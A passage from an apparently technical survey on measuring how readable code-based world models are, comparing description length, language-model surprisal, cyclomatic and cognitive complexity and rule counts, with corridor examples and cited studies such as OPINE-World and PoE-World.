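It makes statistical sense to leave out a rule with little evidence behind it, but an overseer would probably want to know about the door after one collision. The example also shows why a study of readability should report the two terms separately. $L(H)$ measures the text that readers receive, while $L(D \mid H)$ also depends on how the environment behaves and should be reported with held-out accuracy. The total could fall because the program got shorter or because it got more accurate, and only a shorter program could plausibly make prediction easier for a reader.

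### How the choice of code changes the answer

Description length depends on the choice of code, which includes the programming language and how constants are written. The Elias gamma code, a standard code for positive whole numbers, uses $2\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor + 1$ bits for $n$, so 5 takes five bits and 50 takes eleven. In a fixed 32-bit field, each takes 32 bits. Fractions also need a stated precision. A common convention uses $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits for each number fitted to $N$ observations, or about five bits for 1,000 observations.

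The remaining part is the prior, which assigns a probability to every possible program before anyone sees the data. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode a program of probability $p$, so choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a prior.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently found a limit on how much the language can matter, now called the invariance theorem. Let $K_A(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that outputs $x$. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

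$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

This holds because a program written in $B$ will run in $A$ with an interpreter for $B$ in front of it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on $x$.

The constant $c$ hardly matters for a large file, but the corridor programs have only four to sixteen source lines, far fewer than a Python interpreter would need. The theorem therefore places no useful limit on how their ranking by description length could change from one language to another. The theorem also concerns the shortest program, which no general procedure can find, so measuring an actual text gives only an upper bound on the shortest program's length.

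A very narrow language shows how large the effect can be. Suppose its only instruction is to read next states from a list in an agreed order. The five-cell corridor then takes $12 \times \log_2 6 \approx 31$ bits, compared with 255 for the rule version, so the list is the better description by this measure.

The result changes as the corridor gets longer. With $n$ cells and the door and key in the same places, there are $n+1$ possible states instead of six, so the table version needs $2(n+1)$ entries. For a 50-cell corridor, the only change to the rule version is that `range(5)` becomes `range(50)`.

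| | 5 cells | 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table version | 12 | 102 |
| Tokens in the table version | 191 | 1,451 |
| Bits in the bare list of next states | 31 | 579 |
| Tokens in the rule version | 59 | 59 |
| Bits for the number of cells (Elias gamma) | 5 | 11 |

The bare list is longer than the rule version from 27 cells on. Between 5 and 50 cells, the list grows by 548 bits and the rule version by six. Growth is more dependable than a single length because subtracting one length from another in the same language cancels fixed overhead, such as an interpreter. Studies that can vary the size of their environment should report growth. But the arithmetic version also grows by only six bits, since its 4 becomes 49, so growth can distinguish a rule from a table but not a clear rule from an obscure one.

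### Practical estimates

A grammar prior assigns a probability to each way of building an expression. Suppose a condition can take four equally likely forms: a comparison, a negation, two conditions joined by `and`, or a single name. Choosing a form then takes two bits. If eight equally likely terms can fill the gaps in these forms (`x`, `new_x`, `key` and the cell numbers 0 to 4), choosing a term takes three bits. The condition `new_x == 3 and not key` therefore takes 17 bits: two for `and`, eight for the comparison, two for the negation and five for `key`. If the grammar had a fifth form meaning "cell $k$ is locked without the key", the same condition would take about five bits.

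The main attraction of the method is that anyone can check such a sum by hand. The drawback is that the grammar's author decides which ideas have short descriptions. An author who knows that the environment contains doors can make any program about doors look simple, so the author needs to finalize the grammar before anyone sees the programs.

Measuring compressed file size requires no such decisions. A compressor like gzip replaces repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies, which works well on the table version's near-identical rows but does little for a four-line function. The gzip format also adds at least 18 bytes to every file, about a sixth of the arithmetic version's 106 characters. The method is more useful for programs of several hundred lines, but even there, repeated text lowers the measured size whether or not it repeats an idea.

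A language model offers a third estimate. It assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. The sum over the $m$ tokens of a program is a description length:

$$L_{\mathrm{LM}}(H) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Unlike a token count, this sum changes when someone renames a variable. It also reflects what programmers usually write, because the model learned its probabilities largely from their code.

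Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, used this estimate to choose between rewritten programs. They took solutions to programming-contest problems in groups of three and had OpenAI's o4-mini propose eight rewrites of each group, with shared helper functions. Of the rewrites that passed at least as many tests as the originals, they kept the one with the lowest description length according to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Total description length fell by 47 percent and the number of tokens by 34 percent.

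Minimising tokens directly can make programs hard to read. In Perl golf, for example, programmers compete to write the shortest possible Perl program for a task, and the results are notoriously hard to follow. When Kovačič and colleagues selected rewrites by description length, token counts and cyclomatic complexity (a count of paths through the code) also fell, but selecting by either of those measures did not minimise description length.

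Four human judges also compared pairs of rewrites for 19 problems. Of the measures, description length agreed best with their choices, although token count was a reasonable substitute. The judges were co-authors of the paper but did not know the scores. Their instructions put most weight on whether the helper functions could be reused elsewhere, so the comparison supports description length as a measure of good library design. The judges were not asked to predict a program's output.

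Many studies report perplexity, which is easy to confuse with description length. Perplexity is $2^{L_{\mathrm{LM}}/m}$, so it reflects the average surprisal per token and does not depend on the number of tokens. Suppose a table of 1,451 tokens averages 0.2 bits per token and a rule of 59 tokens averages 3 bits. The table has the lower perplexity (1.15 against 8) but the longer description (290 bits against 177).

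The low average for repetitive text may understate the work of reading it. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) compares language models with people who read the same English text twice. When the model's context included the first reading, its surprisal on the second fell almost to zero and no longer predicted how long people took. People do not memorise a page in one reading. Similarly, a language model may assign almost no bits to the fortieth row of a transition table, while a person still has to find that row and read it. A model could also assign few bits to the rules of a well-known game because they appeared in its training data. A description length from a language model should therefore come with the name of the model, its tokenizer and any text that preceded the program.

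### Asking agents to simplify

Rodionov's agents for ARC-AGI-3 apply the same idea without calculating description length. Rodionov's May 2026 study cites minimum description length as the motive for its repeated refactoring prompts. The July study calls these prompts a "practical proxy", not a formal optimisation. The prompts tell the agent to look for shared rules, remove distinctions that the evidence does not force, and move facts about particular levels into data files. This last step leaves the total description length about the same.

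The agent was told that it should be able to explain the game's mechanics "in a few short sentences", which is closer to a human standard of readability than any bit count. Nobody tested whether people who read those sentences could then predict the game.

The July study separates the effect of these prompts from the effects of the agent's other features by comparing four versions of the agent, each adding to the one before. The first keeps only a written description of the game. The second must also maintain a program, the third also receives the simplification prompts, and the fourth adds fixed interfaces and replay checks. Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games. The average scores for relative human action efficiency, with and without simplification prompts, were as follows.

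| Model and effort | Program only | Program and simplification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 33.54 | 30.60 | −2.94 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 44.72 | 53.10 | +8.38 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 51.16 | 58.35 | +7.19 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 69.70 | 73.09 | +3.39 |

Scores were higher with the prompts in three of the four settings. Rodionov suggests that repeated refactoring may harm a weaker agent that has not yet formed a stable model of the game. Even the largest gain is uncertain because each game was run only once. In that setting, the score rose in eleven games, fell in nine and stayed the same in five. One game's score rose from 10.38 to 100, and another's fell from 96.18 to 10.71. The standard error across the 25 games is about 7.5 points, nearly as large as the gain.

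It is also unclear whether simpler programs produced the gains. The agents with simplification prompts used 1.7 to 2.6 times as many tokens, weighted by price, and some prompts told them to look again at earlier frames of the game. The extra thinking and the second look could raise a score without making the program simpler.

Rodionov reports no measure of code size, so it is unclear whether the prompts shortened the code. Size is worth measuring because attempts to condense code can fail. Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini to condense whole software projects into shared libraries, and description length rose in all twelve collections whose results they list. In one case it reached 910 percent of the original, though the code still passed every test. Newer models may do better.

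The missing measurement would be easy to make because Rodionov has published the programs. A fair comparison would use programs that cover the same number of levels, since an agent that gets further in a game needs more rules. This comparison would show whether the prompts work as a simplicity bias. The scores in the table measure how well an agent plays, so measuring readability would still require a test with people.

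### Whether people find shorter descriptions easier

Psychologists have good evidence that people learn and remember compressible things more easily. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (Feldman, 2000), people learned categories defined by combinations of two-valued features. Difficulty rose with the length of the shortest logical formula for the category. In *A Theory of Memory for Binary Sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021), people memorised sequences of two items, such as a high and a low tone, and then tried to detect altered ones. They did better when the sequence had a short description in a small formal language of repetitions.

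These measures also depend on the chosen language. Feldman's formulas use "and", "or" and "not", so expressing "exactly one of A and B" takes four mentions of features. With a symbol for "exactly one", it would take two. A more serious problem is that both studies measured the shortest description of what people learned, and the participants did not read a formula or a program. The three corridor programs behave identically in play, so they share one shortest description, and this research does not show which of the three texts is easier to read. It does suggest that a corridor with one door is easier to learn than twelve arbitrary transitions.

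Research on surprisal provides evidence about the texts themselves. *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan, 2020) used what amounts to a prediction test on 64 single lines of Java from popular projects. Each line had a second version that computed the same result but had swapped operands, or added or removed brackets. A language model trained on Java supplied the surprisal of both versions. Participants saw one version of a line with simple starting values and worked out the result in their heads. The analysis covers 111 people, who answered 32 questions each.

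Correct answers took 21.8 seconds on average for the less surprising version and 23.3 seconds for the more surprising one. Accuracy was also higher for the less surprising version, but the 95 percent interval for the effect included zero. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, cite the experiment as showing lower accuracy for the more surprising version, which overstates the result. The effect on time was clearer when people typed an answer than when they chose between true and false, which is useful to know when designing a prediction test.

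Individual lines varied far more than the averages. One calculation divides 2.0 by a sample size and multiplies the result by a bracketed difference. Removing the brackets around the division shortened the line and lowered the model's surprisal, but the share of correct predictions of its output fell from 93.1 to 57.1 percent, probably because people were unsure whether to divide or multiply first. Any count of length would penalise these brackets, even though they made the output much easier to predict.

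Surprisal may be better at finding the places where people stumble. Abdelsalam and colleagues compared it with brain activity that other researchers had recorded while programmers worked out the output of short pieces of code. Some pieces contained small constructions known to confuse people, such as `V1 + 5 != 0` where `V1 != -5` would do. A language model's perplexity rose sharply at these points, and larger rises were associated with a stronger brain response linked to unexpected input. The arithmetic version's `(s == 3) * (1 - q)` also uses arithmetic for a logical condition. Perplexity might well rise there too, but no one has tested this.

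Ordinary code gives a weaker result. Dodd, Reese and Morgan (2024), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Surprisal and Processing in Programming Languages*, analysed the eye movements of 147 programmers reading Java functions of 11 to 22 lines. Surprisal had no significant effect on how long people looked at a token, though this effect is well established for prose. This may be partly because programmers jump around in code more than readers do in a story.

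Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, found no reliable relationship between perplexity and difficulty for whole programs. One of their tests apparently used the 20 unaltered functions from Nguyen and colleagues' obfuscation study. The rank correlation was 0.26 (p = 0.27), but with only 20 functions and about six answers for each, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong. The correlations were also weak on 50 longer Java methods. They also compared 171 pairs of methods from before and after a change that reviewers had accepted as easier to understand. The earlier method had the higher perplexity in only 47 percent of the pairs.

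Rong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a few extreme values. Type names, constants and separators can have very high surprisal without confusing anyone, and they then dominate the score. The correlation with human difficulty also varied between language models and was negative for some. These tests used perplexity and its peaks, so they do not show whether total description length would do better. A study of the total would have to show that it predicts readers' answers better than a plain token count does.

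### From remembering a program to predicting its output

Even if shorter programs are easier to remember, they may not be easier to predict from. Someone could probably memorize the four lines of the arithmetic version quickly, but they would still have to do the calculation for every new state. In the experiments on concepts and sequences, people had little left to work out once they had learned the pattern, which is why ease of learning was so closely associated with good answers.

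A study could measure the difference by letting half the readers keep the program during the test and taking it away from the others. If description length matters mainly for memory, it should predict answers better for the readers without the program.

Readers may also compress a program themselves. Someone who studies the arithmetic version may realise that it describes a corridor with a locked door, and then answer from that idea without consulting the code. This is efficient and works for everything that can occur in play, but it fails when a walker moves left from cell 4 without the key, the one case in which the program sends the walker through the locked door. Describing this exception to someone who already knows the rule version takes about eight bits: $\log_2 20$ to pick out one of the twenty combinations of state and action, and $\log_2 10$ to give the answer. The exception adds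 almost nothing to the description length, but a reader who leaves it out will get that case wrong.

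## Measuring branching: cyclomatic complexity, nesting and cognitive complexity

Someone working out a program's output by hand has to decide which branch to follow at every condition. Branching measures count these decisions. The counts don't depend on how much text lies between conditions, so they can rank programs quite differently from a line count or a description length. Software teams have long used branching measures to find code that is hard to test or maintain, and existing tools can compute them in seconds. It is less clear whether a low score means people will predict a program's output correctly.

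### Cyclomatic complexity

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976 and defined it on a function's control-flow graph. Each node of the graph is a stretch of code that always runs from beginning to end, and each edge is a possible step from one stretch to another. For a single function with $E$ edges and $N$ nodes, the complexity is

$$M = E - N + 2$$

In the rule version of the corridor program, the first node computes `new_x` and tests the condition after `if`, the second puts the walker back, and the third returns the result. The first node leads to either of the other two, and the second leads to the third. With three edges and three nodes, the complexity is 2, with one path for a blocked move and one for a free move.

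Tools usually compute the same number by counting the decision points and adding one. This is the number of independent paths, which can be combined to form all the others. The total number of possible paths can be far higher. Ten `if` statements in a row have a complexity of 11, but they have 1,024 possible paths if their conditions are unrelated.

The figure of 2 comes from counting everything after `if` as one decision. Python evaluates the condition in parts and stops as soon as the answer is settled. If each part gets its own node, and the `or` in the last line is split the same way, the graph has ten edges and seven nodes, and the complexity is 5. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the guide to a measurement tool for Python, prescribes this finer count, adding one for every `and` and `or`. MathWorks' *Cyclomatic Complexity* and Klocwork's *McCabe Cyclomatic Complexity* leave these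 operators out, so the score under their rules is 2.

This choice affects what the measure can detect. The first draft of the rule version had no door. Under Radon's rules, the draft scores 3 and the finished program scores 5, but both score 2 in a tool that leaves out boolean operators. Radon also adds one for each `assert`, each `with` statement and each comprehension (a compact way of writing a loop that builds a list), so a published score needs the tool's name and version beside it.

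### Nesting and cognitive complexity

Nesting depth is the largest number of control structures, such as conditions and loops, that lie one inside another. The rule version has a depth of 1. Its condition could also take this form, which behaves identically:

```python
    if new_x not in range(5):
        new_x = x
    elif new_x == 3:
        if not key:
            new_x = x
```

The depth is now 2, because the test for the key is inside the test for cell 3. A reader who reaches the inner line has to remember that the outer condition holds. Cyclomatic complexity does not measure this extra work. Qt's *What Is Cyclomatic Complexity* explains that two conditions get the same score whether they follow each other or one contains the other. Python's syntax tree stores each `elif` as an `if` inside the previous `else`, so when depth is computed from the tree, a flat chain of twelve cases appears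 to be twelve levels deep unless the calculation corrects for this.

G. Ann Campbell designed cognitive complexity at SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, to account for nesting. In *Cognitive Complexity*, Campbell (2021) argues that McCabe's measure works well for testability but poorly for maintainability, and deliberately abandons his mathematical model. The score starts at zero and rises by one point for each break in top-to-bottom reading order, such as a condition, a loop or a jump to a label. A condition or loop inside others adds one more point for each level of nesting. A run of the same logical operator adds one point, however long it is.

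Campbell illustrates the difference in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* with two Java functions. The first adds up prime numbers using a loop, a second loop inside it and a condition inside that. These score 1, 2 and 3 points, and a jump back to the outer loop scores 1 more, for a total of 7. The second turns a number into a word with a `switch` statement, which selects one of several cases. The whole `switch` scores 1 point because Campbell considers such statements easy to read.

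Campbell gives both functions a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The second should score 3 by McCabe's formula, because the default case is what happens when no other case applies. Klocwork also leaves the default case out when it counts `switch` statements. The example still shows that two functions with nearly the same cyclomatic complexity can differ greatly in nesting.

The corridor programs score as follows.

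| Measure | Rule version | Rule version with nested conditions | Table version | Arithmetic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic, with boolean operators | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclomatic, without boolean operators | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The rule version's cognitive score of 4 consists of one point for the `if`, one each for the `or` and the `and` in its condition, and one for the `or` in the last line.

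### Why the lowest score does not mark the easiest program

Every measure gives the table and arithmetic versions the lowest possible score, although reading a row from a table and calculating `(s == 3) * (1 - q)` are very different tasks. The table for a 50-cell corridor would also score 1, even with 102 entries. Both versions still distinguish a blocked move from a free one, but the table does it with data and the arithmetic version with multiplication, and neither counts as a decision point.

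Rewriting the programs with explicit conditions makes their hidden decisions visible. In the arithmetic version, the `min` and `max` that keep the walker inside the corridor become two `if` statements. The door takes a third `if` with an `and`, and picking up the key takes an `or`. This brings the cyclomatic complexity to 6 by Radon's rules, one more than the rule version's. The table version could become a chain of twelve `if` statements, with a cyclomatic complexity of 13 and a cognitive complexity of 12. In a language with a `switch` statement, the same twelve cases would still have a cyclomatic complexity of 13, but a cognitive complexity of 1.

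McCabe recommended limiting cyclomatic complexity to 10 per function, but Campbell quotes his admission that this limit seemed unreasonable when a single selection led to many independent cases. A reader who understands one of these cases understands the form of the others. The same applies to code world models that handle many types of object in the same way. For these models, cognitive complexity seems the fairer measure as long as the code uses `switch`.

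Splitting a function can also change the score without making the program easier to read. Moving the corridor program's whole condition for a blocked move into a helper function gives `step()` and the helper a cyclomatic complexity of 3 each by Radon's rules. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, while the total rises from 5 to 6 because every function starts at 1. The total cognitive complexity stays at 4. None of these measures includes the extra work of following a call from one function to another.

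An author can therefore get a low score by using tables, arithmetic or many small helpers. Reporting both the total and the maximum score across all functions that the transition function uses reveals when code has been split into helpers, but not when it relies on tables or arithmetic.

Radon also combines several measures into a maintainability index from 0 to 100, on which higher is better. With $V$ for Halstead volume, $G$ for total cyclomatic complexity, $L$ for source lines and $C$ for the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees, the index is

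$$\frac{100}{171}\left(171 + 50\sin\sqrt{2.4\,C} - 16.2\ln L - 0.23\,G - 5.2\ln V\right)$$

Radon's maintainability index counts a negative result as zero. Four extra decisions lower the index by about half a point, and doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6 points. Raising the share of comments from zero to ten percent adds almost 18 points, whatever the comments contain. Radon's guide calls the index very experimental. It would be a poor choice for a study of readability, since a language model can raise it by adding comments.

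### Branching in 25 programs for one game

In *OPINE-World*, a system for ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 maintains notes in ordinary language, statistics about how each action affects each type of object, and a Python program that predicts the next state. At high reasoning effort, the full system scored 78.4 percent for relative human action efficiency, compared with 1.5 percent for the language model alone. The *OPINE-World* paper also tests whether a program's organisation affects its accuracy and the effort needed to repair it.

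They chose one game, called g50t, because it is demanding. The outcome of a move can depend on earlier moves, objects affect one another, and later levels introduce new mechanics. Every program was based on the same record of 757 actions, which the language model received in batches of six. This kept better exploration from giving any program an advantage. The model worked at low reasoning effort and wrote five programs under each of five conditions:

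- The full system encouraged separate rules for each type of object only where its statistics suggested that this would be easy.
- The monolithic condition required a single transition function for the whole world.
- The type-restricted condition required the rules for each type of object to be in that type's own class, or in a class for relations between types.
- A fourth condition removed the statistics and left the organisation of the code unrestricted.
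- A fifth kept no notes in ordinary language between sessions.

To measure held-out accuracy, the researchers had a random player generate 100,000 new transitions. The program received the true state before each move, and its prediction counted as an exact match only if it got every object in the next state right. A random player may seldom encounter the mechanics of later levels, so errors in predicting them could have little effect on the score.

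They used version 6.0.1 of Radon to calculate the cyclomatic complexity of every function, including helpers. This matters because, as they point out, a short public transition function can leave most of its work to one large helper. They recorded the score of the most complex function and the sum of the top five. They also calculated a 95th percentile in which each function counts in proportion to its number of lines. To measure how concentrated the decisions were, they used an index from economics. If function $k$ contains $d_k$ decisions, the index is

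$$H = \sum_k \left(\frac{d_k}{\sum_j d_j}\right)^2$$

It equals 1 if one function contains every decision, and $1/n$ if $n$ functions each contain an equal share of the decisions. The table gives the average over five programs for each condition.

| Measure | Full system | Monolithic | Type-restricted | No statistics | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cyclomatic complexity | 38.2 | 257.0 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 40.6 |
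| Line-weighted 95th percentile | 37.8 | 257.0 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 40.6 |
| Concentration of decisions | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.045 |
| Maximum nesting depth | 5.0 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Sum of the top five | 117.2 | 337.6 | 126.0 | 134.0 | 110.0 |
| Maximum cognitive complexity | 61.6 | 549.4 | 64.8 | 81.6 | 63.0 |
| Source lines | 1,004 | 915 | 1,107 | 949 | 709 |
| Number of functions | 61.0 | 18.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 | 70.6 |
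| Exact match on held-out transitions (%) | 83.9 | 73.2 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 66.9 |

The researchers used the five cyclomatic and nesting measures to check whether their instructions had produced different structures, and the differences were clear. About two functions with equal shares would give a concentration of 0.476, and about 21 would give 0.048. The weighted percentile adds almost no information beyond the maximum, because the most complex function usually contains more than five percent of the lines. Nesting depth varies much less than complexity. A later study could reasonably report only the maximum, the concentration and the total.

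The five conditions rank very differently by length than by branching. The monolithic programs are shorter than those of the full system, yet their largest function is almost seven times as complex. The rank correlation between average source lines and average maximum complexity is −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. This figure is very rough because it rests on only five averages, and the researchers deliberately made the program structures different. Still, the comparison shows that a line count alone can miss a large difference in how a program is organised.

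Studies commonly find that cyclomatic complexity mostly reflects code length. According to a 2009 study by Jay, Hale and colleagues, quoted in yegor256's lecture slides *Cyclomatic Complexity*, it grows linearly with code size across languages. This finding applies better to a program's total complexity than to the complexity of its most complex function, since each new function adds to the total but need not change the maximum. The total for the g50t programs might therefore follow their length more closely than the maximum does.

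Maximum cyclomatic and cognitive complexity rank the five conditions in the same order, though the monolithic programs score even worse relative to the others on cognitive complexity. Its extra rules matter more for pairs like Campbell's two Java functions, where one has nested loops and the other has a list of cases.

Branching is also only weakly related to held-out accuracy. The rank correlation between maximum complexity and exact match is −0.1, and the monolithic programs were the second most accurate. The full system's lead over them is uncertain, at 10.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 8.5 (standard deviations of 9.3 and 16.5 over five runs each). No one tested whether people could predict what any of these programs would do.

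### Repairs by a language model

Program structure had its clearest effect when the researchers changed a rule of the game. They rotated the relationship between a sliding door's orientation and its direction of movement by 90 degrees, then gave the language model a 250-action record of the modified game. The model made ten repairs in each condition. On average, it changed 4.8 lines (0.75 percent of the program) with the full system and 314.4 lines (46 percent) in the monolithic programs. Repairs took two rounds of rewriting with the full system and five with the monolithic programs.

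The published p-value of 0.00195 is the smallest that ten matched pairs can produce in the test the researchers used, so the full system changed fewer lines in all ten pairs. The repairs were also useful, because the full system's programs predicted unseen transitions in the modified game better afterwards.

High complexity does not fully explain the difference, though. Repairs to the type-restricted programs changed 229.6 lines on average, although in the earlier experiment their largest functions were only slightly more complex than those of the full system. The researchers traced the largest repairs to programs whose object types were wrong and had been chosen too early. Branching scores don't detect this problem, because a program can have many small functions and still represent the world with the wrong types of object.

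The advantage was smaller for changes with wider effects. When a timer began to count down every third move instead of every second move, the full system changed 100.3 lines and the monolithic programs 163.7, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When new levels added mechanics, the full system changed 107.5 lines and the monolithic programs 115.7, and the monolithic programs needed fewer rounds.

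This evidence is about how easily a language model can maintain code. A person might benefit from the same structure, because if changing a door rule takes only a few lines, the rule is probably in one place, where a reader can find it. But that person would have to find the right function among about 61 and know that none of the others affects the door, while someone reading a monolithic program would at least know where to look.

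*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) links branching to difficulty more directly. It tested how well language models from 2024 and 2025 could translate 400 Python programs into a language for formal verification. The models succeeded less often as cyclomatic complexity and loop depth rose. The study grouped the programs by one measure at a time, so differences in length could account for some of this effect. People may also find different things difficult than models do.

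### Evidence from human readers

SonarSource first evaluated cognitive complexity by checking whether developers fixed the code that its tool had flagged. In 22 open-source projects, 77 percent of the teams' responses counted as acceptance of the measure. But developers may rewrite code just because a tool reports it, so this is weak evidence that they understood the code better.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, provide much stronger evidence. They searched for code comprehension experiments whose data they could obtain, and found ten, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations in total. They calculated the cognitive complexity of each snippet and correlated it with its readers' average results. They then combined the correlations across experiments, separately for time, correctness and other outcomes.

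| Outcome | Experiments | Snippets | Range of correlations | Combined correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.52 to 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Ratings of understandability | 4 | 203 | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.00 |

People took longer on snippets with higher cognitive complexity and rated them as harder to understand. The effect on time is large by the usual standards of psychology, but it applies to averages over many readers, so a score would predict one person's time less well. Muñoz Barón and colleagues did not separate branching from length, and snippets with more conditions usually have more lines, so some of the extra time may come from length.

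Correctness is the outcome closest to readability as a prediction test would measure it, and it is only weakly related to complexity. In at least one experiment, people did better on the more complex snippets. The combined figure also mixes different tasks. In two of the six experiments participants worked out a program's output, while in others they answered questions or filled in missing code.

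Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people made up for harder code by spending more time on it, which would leave correctness almost unchanged. If so, branching could have a larger effect on correctness when time is short, which matters for an overseer who has to check many predictions in a day. A study could test this by giving some readers a strict time limit and others no limit.

A 2013 study by Kasto and Whalley, described by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, provides some support for this idea. It compared several measures with students' answers in the final exam of a first Java course. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with performance on questions that asked for a program's output, but no measure did so for questions that asked students to explain code in plain English. Exam time is usually limited, which may be why complexity was related to students' accuracy.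 The programs had only one or two functions, and the students were beginners.

Branching may affect how hard a program is to trace without affecting how hard its purpose is to understand. A study that only asks readers to explain a world model could therefore miss this effect.

Feigenspan, Apel and colleagues (2011), however, found no correlation between software measures and graduate students' speed and accuracy on maintenance tasks. Muñoz Barón and colleagues also cite Jbara and Feitelson's 2014 study of regular code among those in which measures sometimes failed to correlate with time or correctness. Regular code repeats the same structure, like the corridor table written as twelve `if` statements. A count of decisions includes every repetition in full, although a reader who has understood the first few cases can probably skim the rest.

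Brain imaging has not settled the question. In a 2018 study by Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues, 16 students worked out the output of 12 short Java programs in a scanner. The researchers treated a drop in activity in certain brain areas as a sign of concentration. Contrary to expectation, higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with less concentration. Higher values of Halstead's measures, and of a count of how many earlier values each step depends on, were associated with more concentration. This would fit the arithmetic version, which has no branches but makes the reader keep track of several values. With only 12 programs, the result could easily be due to chance, as the researchers warned.

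Applying any of these results to code world models requires a large extrapolation. Only two of the ten experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues analysed included snippets with a cognitive complexity above 15, the threshold above which SonarSource's tool reports a function as too complex, and the highest score was 46. In the g50t programs, the most complex function averaged 61.6 in the full system and 549.4 in the monolithic condition.

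## Counting rules and how they interact

The table version of the corridor program has twelve entries, but four rules explain the corridor, one each for movement, the walls, the door and the key. Someone who has learned a rule can apply it to states they have never seen, which is the main reason to count rules instead of lines or decisions.

A rule here is a part of the program that specifies the conditions under which something happens (its preconditions) and what changes as a result (its effect).

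### What can serve as a rule

In ordinary code, a branch together with its effect can count as a rule. For example, the wall branch in the corridor program with nested conditions moves the walker back to `x` if `new_x` is outside the corridor.

A planning operator is a more formal kind of rule. It lists what must be true before an action and what the action changes, often in the planning language PDDL. Li and colleagues count operators as one kind of executable code that can express a transition. The number of operators depends on how general each one is. One operator could cover every step to the right, or there could be four, one for each pair of neighbouring cells.

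The functions in a program can also serve as rules. In CASSANDRA, Lymperopoulos and colleagues write each check on an action as its own function, and the action goes ahead only if every check passes. Other functions return the changes to the state instead of the whole next state. When a prediction is wrong, the language model proposes revisions that each add, remove or replace one function. The system keeps a revision only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of transitions. The final code for a simulated theme park was 94.5 percent accurate at predicting whether an action would succeed, compared with 85.9 percent for the unrevised code.

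Functions are easy to count because their boundaries are visible, but some are much harder to apply than others. In the theme park, the excitement added by each duplicate ride decays geometrically. This could count as one rule, but a reader would need a calculator to predict the result.

### How PoE-World turns many programs into one prediction

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) takes the idea of separate rules furthest. It builds world models for two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, out of many small programs called experts. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. A separate object detector gives the programs a list of objects and their velocities.

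The language model GPT-4o first explains an observed change in words, for example that a player touching a ladder gets a vertical velocity of −4. It then turns each explanation into a Python function that changes one attribute of one type of object. One published example sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 when the player stands on a conveyor belt and presses nothing.

The system treats each function as a set of probabilities. The value that the function sets gets a high probability, and every other value gets a small one. If the function does not set an attribute, or its condition is false, all values of that attribute get the same probability. The combined probability of a value $v$ is

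$$p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability from function $i$, $\theta_i$ is that function's weight, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all values add up to one. A function that gives every value the same probability cancels out, so a reader can ignore it after checking that its condition is false. The system repeats the calculation for each attribute and multiplies the results to get the probability of a complete next state.

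An optimisation procedure chooses the weights that make the observed transitions most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The system then deletes every function with a weight below 0.01, and repeats the whole process when new observations arrive. It also learns a few hard constraints. For example, the feet of a player on a conveyor belt must line up with the top of the belt. A state that satisfies none of the constraints gets a probability of zero.

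Suppose the walker in the corridor is in cell 2 without the key and moves right. A move program predicts cell 3 and a door program predicts cell 2. Each program gives the cell it predicts a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four cells 0.025. The combined prediction depends on the programs' weights, so a reader needs to know them to work it out.

| Programs and weights | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Other cells together |
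|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1, door 1 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |
| Move 1, door 2 | 97.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Move 1, a copy of move 1, door 2 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

The text of the door program is the same in all three rows. In the last row, a second copy of the move program cancels the door program's larger weight without adding a new rule. Refitting the weights would probably correct this. But a reader who sees that the door program has a weight of 2 still can't tell what the model will predict without finding every other program that affects the walker's position.

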